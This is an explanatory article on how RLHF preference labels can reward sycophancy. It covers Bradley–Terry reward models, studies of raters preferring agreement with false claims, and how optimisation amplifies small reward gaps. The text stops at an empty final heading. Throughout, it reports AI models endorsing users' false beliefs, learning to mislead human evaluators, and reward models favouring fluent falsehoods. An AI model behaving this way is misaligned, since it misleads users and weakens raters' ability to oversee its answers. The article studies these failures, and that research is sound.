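# Separating rater satisfaction from rater-confirmed correctness in preference data

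## What does a preference label measure?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, including chat assistants, on people's judgements. People compare answers written by a language model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give answers that people would choose. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts choosing the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish with naming the president of the United States. People's preferences are more or less the only basis for judging the poems, whereas the question about the president has a right answer, which people may or may not prefer.

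Assistants get both kinds of request, and developers often collect the same kind of feedback on both. A rater who prefers one of two answers may mean that it was correct, or only that it was pleasant to read. When a rater chooses a false answer because it is pleasing, training on that choice encourages the model to produce more answers like it. This is one suspected cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false claim or unsound view.

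### From a choice to a reward

RLHF starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have trained it to imitate example answers. Someone writes a prompt, the model produces two answers, and a rater picks one. Thousands of these choices make up the preference data. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, raters instead ranked four to nine answers at a time, and OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Anthropic, the developer of Claude, let raters mark how strongly they preferred the winner, then discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In each case, the next step uses a list of winning and losing answers without the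 raters' reasons.

From that list developers fit a reward model: a language model adapted to return a single number, the reward, for a given prompt and answer. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the results of paired contests into scores. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

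The function σ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference. Fitting the model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which Lambert writes as minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the data.

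The formula can also be used to estimate rewards from votes. If 60 out of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting lead for A is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, regardless of why those 60 chose it.

In the last step the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty stops the assistant from drifting too far from the model it started as. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal for a prompt x as

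$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where π is the assistant's distribution over answers y, π_base is the distribution it began with, and KL is a standard measure of the distance between them. The number β sets the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training pushes towards high-reward answers; under that pressure a lean towards agreement in the reward can become a stronger lean in behaviour. Nobody goes back to the raters at this stage, or to the facts.

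RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes a newer part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running code against tests. Where such a check exists, the reward can depend directly on correctness. Much advice and explanation can't be checked this way, so developers still rely on somebody's judgement.

### Three quantities in one click

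Suppose a user with flu writes that antibiotics cure it, so they plan to finish some tablets left over from last winter, and asks how many days to take them. One answer congratulates the user on acting early and suggests five days. The other explains that flu is caused by a virus, that antibiotics act on bacteria and won't help, and that a pharmacist can suggest something for the symptoms. A rater compares the two answers and picks the first.

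Three quantities matter for interpreting that click. *Approval*, or satisfaction, is how much the rater liked the answer, whether or not it is right. *Confirmed correctness* is the rater's verdict that the answer is right, which can be mistaken. *Ground truth* is whether the answer is right, as settled by a reference answer, a test, an expert check or a later outcome. In this case the correction is right, and the answer that won is an agreeable falsehood, a false answer that pleases, here by endorsing what the user already believed. The click doesn't show whether the rater believed that answer or doubted it but found it kinder. A click on the correction would be nearly as hard to interpret, because the rater might know about antibiotics or might just like the mention of a pharmacist.

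Real data collection has come very close to this example. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), crowdworkers made 1,330 comparisons of answers to prompts built around 266 misconceptions. They saw only the prompt and the answers, were told not to check facts elsewhere, and had to say which answer was better. The form had no place to record what each of them believed about the misconception.

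Raters can also judge answers by different criteria. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking the same person twice would not reveal the difference. OpenAI deliberately had InstructGPT labellers prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same pair of answers could in principle have been ranked differently in the two stages. Lambert also cautions that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown; sometimes all the answers shown are wrong.

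Among real users, higher accuracy does not seem to bring higher approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave about 400 people one of four versions of the same model, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails. In separate benchmark tests that repeatedly challenged the model's answers, the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement was 81.9% accurate, against 59.6% for the unmodified model and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic version. Participants nevertheless rated it the least respectful and least satisfying of the four. Because the accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, the study doesn't show that anyone disliked a particular true answer. The sycophantic versions also earned no significantly higher ratings than the unmodified model, so participants seem to have lowered their ratings for being corrected rather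 than raised them for extra flattery.

### Why a false answer wins, and what would help

At least four things could have led the rater to the flu answer, and they call for different repairs.

The rater may share the false belief. Many people think antibiotics work on flu, and one of them would sincerely choose the answer that agrees. Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement. A separate question about correctness doesn't help here, because the rater will answer that the false claim is right. More raters may not help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) examines when averaging removes a bias. The paper is concerned with whether stress shifts raters' judgements, which remains a hypothesis, but the same arithmetic applies here. Independent errors scattered around the right value average out as the data grows, while a bias in one direction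 remains however many labels one collects. A common misconception creates this second kind of error. Correcting it requires knowledge from outside the rater, through an expert check, sources to read, or the selection of raters who have done well on questions with known answers.

Other raters have no firm belief and no means of forming one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and ten minutes to judge a program. Such time limits are realistic for paid labelling. These raters need evidence, tools, a critique that points to the weak spot, or the chance to judge once the consequences are visible. It is sometimes hard to tell whether raters couldn't check an answer or just didn't. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful"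 but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing web links that led nowhere, though testing a link takes only a few seconds. In such cases, better instructions or payment that depends on accuracy might help more than extra information.

Style can also sway raters. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people accept flawed answers that are assertive, sycophantic or long. A reward model can learn a similar bias. Anthropic's researchers wrote a polished account of US presidential elections that put the number of electors at 270 (there are 538; 270 is the number needed to win) and compared it with an answer that admitted ignorance. Their reward model scored the polished answer much higher. The researchers suspected that the hand-written example was unlike anything in the training data, so it is weak evidence about ordinary answers. Still,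 it is the kind of error one would expect if the model had learned to reward fluency instead of accuracy. A rater swayed by style will often call the answer correct as well, so asking about correctness separately catches only part of the problem. It may help to have raters practice on cases with known answers or to give them a critic that names the error. Because length and tone are visible in the text, developers can also try to remove their influence from the reward afterwards.

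Finally, the rater may know that antibiotics don't cure flu and prefer the first answer anyway. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater can prefer an answer because it feels supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even if the rater doesn't share the user's belief. More expertise or evidence would not help this rater, who already knows which answer is correct but was never asked. A separate question about correctness should recover that judgment, provided the developer then gives it weight in the reward.

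Any mixture of these motives can produce the same 60–40 split, and therefore the same lead of 0.41. We cannot tell from the choices alone which fix the dataset needs.

### Hired annotators and users

Much preference data comes from paid raters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, screened them with a test and gave them detailed instructions. Most of their prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors were usually judging answers to other people's questions. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own messages and then chose between the replies, which made them more like users. Anthropic's researchers agreed with these crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance, so pay and screening did not produce a common standard.

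Users who click a thumbs-up in a chat window have no instructions or training, and they rate a single answer without comparing it to another. They also have a personal stake in the rating, because any belief the answer corrects is their own. But a user may know things that an annotator can't, such as whether a suggested repair fixed the boiler. OpenAI has used this kind of data as a reward signal alongside others that score qualities such as correctness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

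It may therefore matter a good deal whether the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Lambert lists this as an open question and credits John Schulman with inspiring it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that labels from the prompt's author produce more sycophantic models, because the author is the person most likely to hold the belief expressed in the prompt.

Existing datasets give only a hint. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, with choices by annotators in five countries for a dataset about diverse values. The Arena votes leaned clearly towards the more validating answer on false moral or interpersonal claims, while the annotators' choices leaned slightly the other way. The two groups saw different prompts, answers and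 instructions, so the contrast can't be attributed to who the raters were.

### When agreement is no fault

If a user writes that antibiotics do nothing for flu, a warm "yes, that's right" is correct. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic from genuine agreement by comparing the user's claim c, the model's response y and the true answer y\*. Agreement is sycophantic when y = c but y\* ≠ c, and genuine when the claim is true. Lavish praise of the user is a separate behaviour that can accompany a right or wrong answer.

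Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise treat agreement as a failure only where the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They also separate out claims that should not be labelled "true" or "false", such as religious convictions and personal experiences. Their analysis suggests that even good data can teach a reward model a general link between agreeing and scoring well. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will reward agreement for sound reasons, and the model may still learn that link. Penalising all agreement would be a poor fix because it would also penalise the assistant for confirming true claims.

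### Measuring the divergence

Two measures for comparing remedies are the *reward gap* and the share of prompts on which that gap is positive. For each prompt, the gap is the average reward of answers that endorse a false claim minus the average reward of answers that correct it. A positive gap means that endorsing the claim is rewarded more on average. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Raw rewards from different reward models may not share a scale, so the share of prompts with a positive gap is often easier to compare than the gap's size.

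Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap equals the average log-odds with which endorsing answers beat correcting ones, so one lopsided defeat can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose ten endorsing answers are each paired with the same correction. Nine of them win 60% of the time, contributing about +0.41 each. The tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time, contributing about −4.60. The average is roughly −0.09, so the gap favours the correction even though raters usually chose the falsehood in nine of the ten pairs.

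The *false approval rate*, which Wen and colleagues call the human false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that raters mark as correct. "Approval" here follows their use of "human approval" to mean a judgment that an answer is correct, not satisfaction with it. In their reading task, evaluators stated their confidence that the model's answer was right, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance. Before the model had any RLHF, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its wrong answers in one set of trials. The rate should be read alongside the share of right answers that raters accept, because a rater who rejects everything would have a false approval rate of zero.

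Neither the false approval rate nor the reward gap can replace the other. If a rater knows that antibiotics don't cure flu but prefers the kinder, incorrect answer, their choice widens the reward gap. It doesn't add to the false approval rate, because they would mark the answer wrong if asked. Raters may also accept a buggy program in large numbers because it looks sound. This raises the false approval rate but doesn't widen the reward gap, because the user had no false belief for the program to endorse.

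## How often do human raters prefer agreement with a false claim?

A team at Anthropic led by Mrinank Sharma studied this question in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by analyzing existing preference data and by showing people a false answer beside a correct one and counting their choices.

### Anthropic's two tests

The team took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic collected to train its early assistants. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then estimated how much each feature contributed to winning:

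$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal, while $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The formula resembles Bradley–Terry, with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference in rewards. It predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

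With other features equal, raters were more likely to prefer the answer that better matched the user's views, and this match was consistently one of the strongest predictors of their choice. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. That would turn an even split into 56–44, equivalent to a reward lead of about 0.24. Raters also favoured the more truthful answer, other things being equal, though the paper's chart ranks truthfulness fifth, behind agreement, authority, empathy and relevance. An answer that was more agreeable but less truthful would gain from the first difference and lose from the second, so its net advantage should be less than six points.

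The regression's more serious limitation for our purposes is that the team asked GPT-4 which answer agreed better with the user's preferences, biases and beliefs, but not whether those beliefs were true. Agreeing with a user who is wrong about antibiotics therefore counts the same as agreeing with one who is right. The result shows that raters favoured agreement, but not how often they favoured agreement with a false claim.

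The team's other test used the 266 misconceptions it put to crowdworkers, all claims the team believed to be false. To get the false answers, the researchers told a model to deceive readers as persuasively as it could, sampled 4,096 attempts and kept the one a reward model scored highest. In the false answer supporting the claim that the sun looks yellow from space, the model wrote that filters on NASA's cameras make it appear white. The same model wrote the corrections when told to refute the belief. The team sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave to each being true.

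Crowdworkers tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The paper plots these rates but gives no overall percentage for people. Its figures of 95% and 45% are for a reward model's choices.

These false answers were much more persuasive than an ordinary mistake, and the crowdworkers were not the people who held the beliefs. The test therefore measures how well non-experts without sources detect a skilful falsehood, and provides rather little evidence of how much people enjoy being agreed with. Some of the harder items are also debatable, such as the claim that learning a foreign language improves critical thinking. The researchers warned that a few of their "misconceptions" might be true, in which case a rater who chose the agreeing answer made no mistake.

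### Grading the claim as well as the answer

To address the question the regression left open, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta checked whether the user was right. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment (the five-country dataset about diverse values). They kept only the conversations in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783 examples.

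A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded them in two steps. It first gave each claim one of seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. For example, "turmeric cures arthritis" counts as unsupported, and "remote work is more productive" counts as contested. The model then rated each answer on a seven-step scale of agreeableness, from strong challenge to explicit validation. Together, the label and rating determine whether an answer is flagged for *inappropriate agreement*, which means failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting, or *inappropriate pushback*, which means disputing a valid claim.

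The main measure is a margin, calculated as the percentage of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one. Community Alignment annotators chose from four answers at a time, so the team compared the chosen answer with each of the other three.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Margin (points) | Equally agreeable | Pairs |
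|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 69.8% | 32,891 |

"Equally agreeable" means that both answers got the same score, so the rater could not choose a more agreeable one. Without those pairs, raters picked the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. HH-RLHF therefore has a larger margin than Arena because it has fewer equal pairs. Equal pairs explain only part of the low margin in Community Alignment.

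These totals still mix deserved and undeserved agreement, so the flag for inappropriate agreement is closer to what we want to measure. In Chatbot Arena, only the chosen answer had the flag in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected answer had it in 8.8%. So when exactly one answer wrongly agreed with the user, voters chose it about 55% of the time. The same calculation gives about 58% for HH-RLHF and 50% for Community Alignment, which means raters slightly preferred the wrong answer in two of the three datasets and had no preference in the third.

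The lean varies a great deal with the kind of claim. These are the margins, in percentage points, for some of the groups that the team reported:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
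| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Moral and interpersonal content covers users' judgements of other people and of right and wrong. In one of the team's examples, a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould plans to ruin the landlord's ratings from multiple accounts. A sycophantic answer goes along with the plan, while a better one sympathises and suggests a single honest review. Among the groups in this table, Chatbot Arena voters most strongly preferred the more agreeable answer when a claim of this kind was invalid.

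That figure needs careful interpretation because Arena prompts in the sample contained 2.5 claims on average, and the team classified each prompt by its least valid claim. A prompt in the "invalid, moral" group might therefore combine a false factual claim with a separate, reasonable moral one.

### How reliable is the grader?

The Meta analysis relies entirely on a language model to judge who is right. To check the model, three of the researchers labelled 299 answers by hand, discussed their disagreements, and took the majority verdict. The model matched that verdict 92% of the time, and it matched expert labels on 93% of 99 further examples. In all 24 of its disagreements with the researchers' verdict, the model flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority did not. It therefore probably overstates how common inappropriate agreement is, although some of the excess should cancel out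 when it applies the same standard to both answers in a pair.

Those percentages come from the yes-or-no flag, but the margins come from the seven-step scale, which is less reliable. When two other language models regraded the data, any two of the three graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or that the two were equal, in only 54% to 61% of the Arena and HH-RLHF pairs that all three had graded. The overall margin was still positive with every grader, ranging from +7.1 to +10.6 for HH-RLHF, +8.6 to +10.2 for Chatbot Arena, and +1.5 to +3.4 for Community Alignment.

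Random grading errors would tend to pull a margin towards zero, so the real preference for agreement could be somewhat stronger than measured. Errors that the grader shares with the raters would be harder to notice. If the grader accepts a popular misconception as true, it will count agreement with that misconception as appropriate, and raters are likely to be fooled in the same cases.

### A general taste for flattery, or a local bias?

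These results may mean that people reward flattery in general, or that the bias is confined to certain claims, users and instructions. The breakdown by validity lets us compare these explanations, because a general taste for flattery should produce a positive margin whether or not the user is right.

Some of the evidence fits the general explanation. The overall margin was positive in every dataset and under every grader, and it was larger when users signalled that they wanted validation or treated the matter as settled, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues call low openness. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin was +21.8 with low-openness users and +13.4 with users who invited criticism.

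In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers' margin of preference for agreement on moral and interpersonal claims fell from +14.7 points when the claim was contested to +3.4 when it was invalid. In Community Alignment, the margin fell from +3.3 to −2.3. It rose only in Chatbot Arena, but even there, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, by 3.5 points, when users made an invalid claim but were open to criticism.

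Some of raters' apparent preference for agreement seems to be a reasonable dislike of being corrected when they are right. Chosen answers were less likely than rejected ones to dispute a valid claim, by a net 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena and 2.5 points in HH-RLHF. The net preference for inappropriate agreement was smaller, at 2.0 and 2.3 points respectively.

A rater who marks down an assistant for disputing a true statement is doing what a developer would want, but Sharma's regression could not have distinguished this rater from one who wants to be flattered.

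On balance, the local explanation fits better. The labels also may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that three families of open models were about as sycophantic before preference training as after it. But every dataset showed some local bias, and it can be large, as with the moral claims in Chatbot Arena. Community Alignment's annotators in the United States favored agreement with invalid factual claims by 10.1 points, though this estimate is imprecise because it comes from 375 pairs, or about 125 separate choices. The same group leaned against agreement by 14.2 points on contested claims that users made about themselves.

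Differences in content may explain some of Community Alignment's low overall margin. About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples involved factual claims, against 59% in Community Alignment, where users talked about themselves far more often. Chatbot Arena had the largest share of low-openness users. Its two answers usually came from different models, so voters may have picked the more capable model, which also happened to be the more agreeable one. Language doesn't explain Community Alignment's low margin, because the margin in its English-language part was even smaller, at +0.7. Isolating the effect of instructions would require giving the same pairs of answers to similar raters under different instructions.

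### Warmth and substance in personal advice

Arena voters leaned most towards agreement on moral and interpersonal claims, which are common in requests for advice. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, looked at 1,404 such requests in three preference datasets. They had a language model mark whether each answer comforted the user, used hedged and indirect language, offered ways of coping without changing the situation, or accepted the user's framing of the problem.

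Preferred answers were significantly more likely to comfort and to hedge. They did not differ from rejected answers in how often they stopped at coping advice or accepted the user's framing. Of these four behaviors, accepting the framing is the closest to endorsing a false belief. In one of the paper's examples, a longboarder who has had some bad falls and was nearly hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. An answer that accepts the framing offers tips for courage, while one that challenges it points out that the fear is useful. On this evidence, raters more clearly favored answers that comforted or hedged than answers that accepted a mistaken premise.

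The manner of a reply is a poor guide to whether it is wrong, though. *FIGS* (2026), a later sycophancy benchmark, checked the same scoring method and found that it counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings as emotional validation, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. A rater who prefers the kinder of two correct answers would therefore raise the score. Some of the preferences also aren't human, because 99 of the requests came from UltraFeedback, a dataset built from AI feedback. The 2026 version of the work, *ELEPHANT*, also concludes that preference datasets reward social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences it found across four datasets as small.

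People may respond more strongly to sycophancy when the conflict is their own. Cheng (2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, in which people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In one experiment, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with the model. Naveed and Fain, by contrast, found no significant rise in ratings for sycophantic models when people discussed policy or got feedback on emails. Nobody has compared the two designs directly, but the difference would make sense if approval depends on how much the user has at stake. That explanation would also fit the Arena result on moral claims, since Arena voters write their own prompts.

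### Votes in public model rankings

Chatbot Arena's votes also produce a public leaderboard that many people treat as a measure of model quality. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. This prevents a model's reputation from affecting the result, but the voter's own beliefs can still affect it. Voting is also voluntary, and *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that the data reflect people's decisions both to use the site and to vote. Someone whose belief has just been corrected may be more or less likely to vote, and we can't determine which from the votes alone.

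The best-documented bias in these rankings is people's preference for longer and more heavily formatted answers, which the leaderboard's default view has adjusted for since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). The usual method adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length and in the number of headings, list items and bold passages. None of these features measures whether an answer agrees with the user or is true, so a model that wins votes by validating its users would keep those votes after the adjustment, unless its validating answers were also longer or more heavily formatted.

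It isn't clear that style should always count as a bias. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a ranking backed by the French government, notes that earlier work on the Arena could not determine whether presentation swayed voters or whether they used it as a genuine sign of quality. The paper also cautions that such rankings measure preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) goes further, arguing that voting favours answers that seem helpful and only weakly constrains correctness and honesty.

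That criticism concerns the design, not how often voters chose false answers. The closest thing to a count is the Meta team's finding that Arena voters picked the answer that agreed with a false claim in about 55% of the pairs that offered a clear choice. The bias per vote is small, but on such prompts a model would be slightly more likely to win a vote by agreeing.

### How accurate labels can still teach agreement

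Even accurate labels can teach a reward model to favour agreement, and a simple calculation shows how strongly.

Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees, and they always choose the correct answer. If the user is right in 800 of the comparisons, the raters will choose the agreeing answer 800 times and the disagreeing answer 200 times. A reward model that can detect agreement but can't tell which claims are true will fit these choices best by scoring the agreeing answer higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. It will then give the same bonus to an answer that agrees with the user who wants to treat flu with antibiotics. More labels of the same kind would make the estimate of this bonus more precise but wouldn't reduce it.

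A reward model that could recognise every false claim would not have this problem, because it could learn to reward agreement in the 800 cases and correction in the other 200. Real reward models can presumably recognise some false claims but not others. Agreement is usually visible in the wording of an answer, whereas recognising a false claim takes knowledge of the subject. We should therefore expect the tendency to reward agreement to be strongest on subjects the reward model has learned least about.

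Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility because the margins they measured were often largest where agreement was appropriate. They did not train models on the three datasets, so they have not shown that it happens. They suggest checking the mix of claims before training and giving more weight to the underrepresented kinds, so that the data contain enough cases in which the user is wrong and the preferred response corrects them.

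## What does training on approval do to a model?

Preference data usually favours wrongful agreement only slightly, as in the 55–45 split among Chatbot Arena voters, but the effect on the model depends on how strongly training optimises for reward. A small reward advantage can leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged or turn an occasional error into its usual answer.

### How a small lead in reward grows

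RLHF raises the reward while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If training achieves the best possible balance between the two, the result has a simple form, which Shapira and colleagues use as the basis of their analysis:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

Training multiplies the original probability of each answer y by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, that grows with the answer's reward. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one again. In this idealised picture, training only makes some of the answers that the model could already write more common and others rarer.

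Now take a prompt that contains a false claim, and sort the possible answers into those that endorse the claim and those that correct it. Let p be the starting model's rate of endorsement, $m_1$ the average weight of the endorsing answers and $m_0$ the average weight of the corrections. The rate after training, p′, follows from

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

Endorsement therefore becomes more common exactly when $m_1 > m_0$, meaning that endorsing answers make up a larger share, by weight, of the high-reward answers than of all the answers the model would have written.

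Suppose 20% of a model's answers about antibiotics and flu endorse the claim that antibiotics cure flu, and the rest correct it. The odds of endorsement are then 0.25. For simplicity, suppose also that all the endorsing answers share one reward and all the corrections share another. If raters prefer the endorsing answer 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula puts its reward log 1.5 above the correction's. With β set to 4, training multiplies the odds by $1.5^4$, or about 5.06, which raises them to 1.27. The model now endorses the claim about 56% of the time. The rate would stay at 20% if raters split evenly, and fall to about 5% if only 40% of them preferred the endorsing answer.

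The same calculation for other values gives these rates of endorsement, all starting from 20%:

| Raters preferring the endorsing answer | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 23% | 36% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 56% | 94% |

These values of β are only illustrations, because the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. In general, though, stronger optimisation makes a model more truthful on prompts where raters tend to prefer the correction, and less truthful where they tend to prefer the alternative. Weaker optimisation would reduce both the harm and the improvement.

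The change also depends on how often the model endorsed the claim before training. A model that started at 1% would reach about 5% under the conditions that took the other model to 56%. Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting rate. This is close to zero when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, as it does when it is sure of its facts whatever the user believes.

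### Which comparisons create the gap

To show whether agreement is rewarded more than correction, preference data must include pairs with one answer of each kind, because only these pairs can place the two groups on a common scale. If both answers endorse antibiotics for flu and a rater picks the one with clearer instructions, that choice raises one endorsing answer relative to the other but gives no information about how either compares with a correction. Likewise, a choice between two corrections gives no information about how either compares with an endorsement.

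This is why the reward gap equals the average log-odds on mixed pairs, which Shapira and colleagues prove for the case where the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices exactly. To reverse the gap on a prompt, a developer therefore needs different labels on its mixed pairs. Labels on pairs of equally mistaken answers would not help, even if there were thousands of them and raters chose carefully.

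The proof treats each prompt separately and assumes unlimited labels. A real reward model generalises from one prompt to another, so it can also learn to favour agreement from prompts on which the user was right. Raters' choices also don't always fit the formula, which assumes that every answer can be placed on a single scale. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers whose mixed pairs lean towards agreement by 0.32 on average, yet the best-fitting rewards are 0.07 lower for the agreeing answers.

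They also give a limit on how far this can go. If the fitted model misjudges the probability of winning a mixed pair by ε on average, and all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

$$\text{reward gap} \;\geq\; \text{average log-odds on mixed pairs} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

If probabilities are between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the last term is about 0.22. A consistent 60–40 preference for agreement contributes 0.41, which would still guarantee a positive gap, but a 55–45 preference contributes only 0.20 and would not guarantee one.

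### When rare answers decide the outcome

The average gap reliably predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak. The weights grow exponentially with reward, so stronger optimisation gives more influence to the few answers with the highest rewards.

Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1. Endorsing answers earn 0, except for one in twenty that is unusually persuasive and earns 3. The average reward is then 1 for corrections and 0.15 for endorsements. With β at 1, endorsement falls from 20% to about 15%, as the averages would suggest. With β at 2, it rises to about 42%, because the higher β gives the rare persuasive answers much more weight. The reverse can also happen. In an example by Shapira and colleagues, agreement earns more on average, but a few corrections with very high rewards make it less common. So a developer who checks only the average reward gap before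 a long training run could wrongly predict whether endorsement will rise or fall.

### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they are not sure. In others the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether the model is certain. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorse the user's position and 64 that correct it, by instructing a model either to support the position or to put accuracy first.

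On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user earned a higher average reward than the ones that corrected the user. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged the model's answer than when the user suggested a wrong one. The share was similar for all three public reward models tested, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. All three were small by commercial standards, though, and larger models may recognise more errors.

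Other details make the 30–40% figure uncertain. Some of the gap may reflect style, because the instruction to support the user may have produced a more encouraging tone, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Some prompts also contained no false claim, so agreeing with the user does no harm. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer.

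The researchers then used best-of-N selection to test whether the gap predicts behaviour. This method draws N answers from a model, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward. It applies optimisation pressure without further training, and a larger N applies more. With N at 10, an answer that outscores 90% of the model's other answers becomes 3.9 times as likely to appear, while one in the middle of the range almost disappears.

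A larger N made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative gap. A result like this is almost guaranteed mathematically, since the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. The test is still informative because a gap measured on one language model's instructed answers predicted whether selection would make a different model's ordinary answers more or less sycophantic.

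They also compared a single model before and after full RLHF and found it more sycophantic afterwards. Yang, Zehr and colleagues, however, saw little change across three model families. The results may be compatible. If the reward is higher for correcting the user on most prompts but higher for agreeing on a large minority, the two effects could roughly cancel in one model and not in another.

### Watching the effect grow during training

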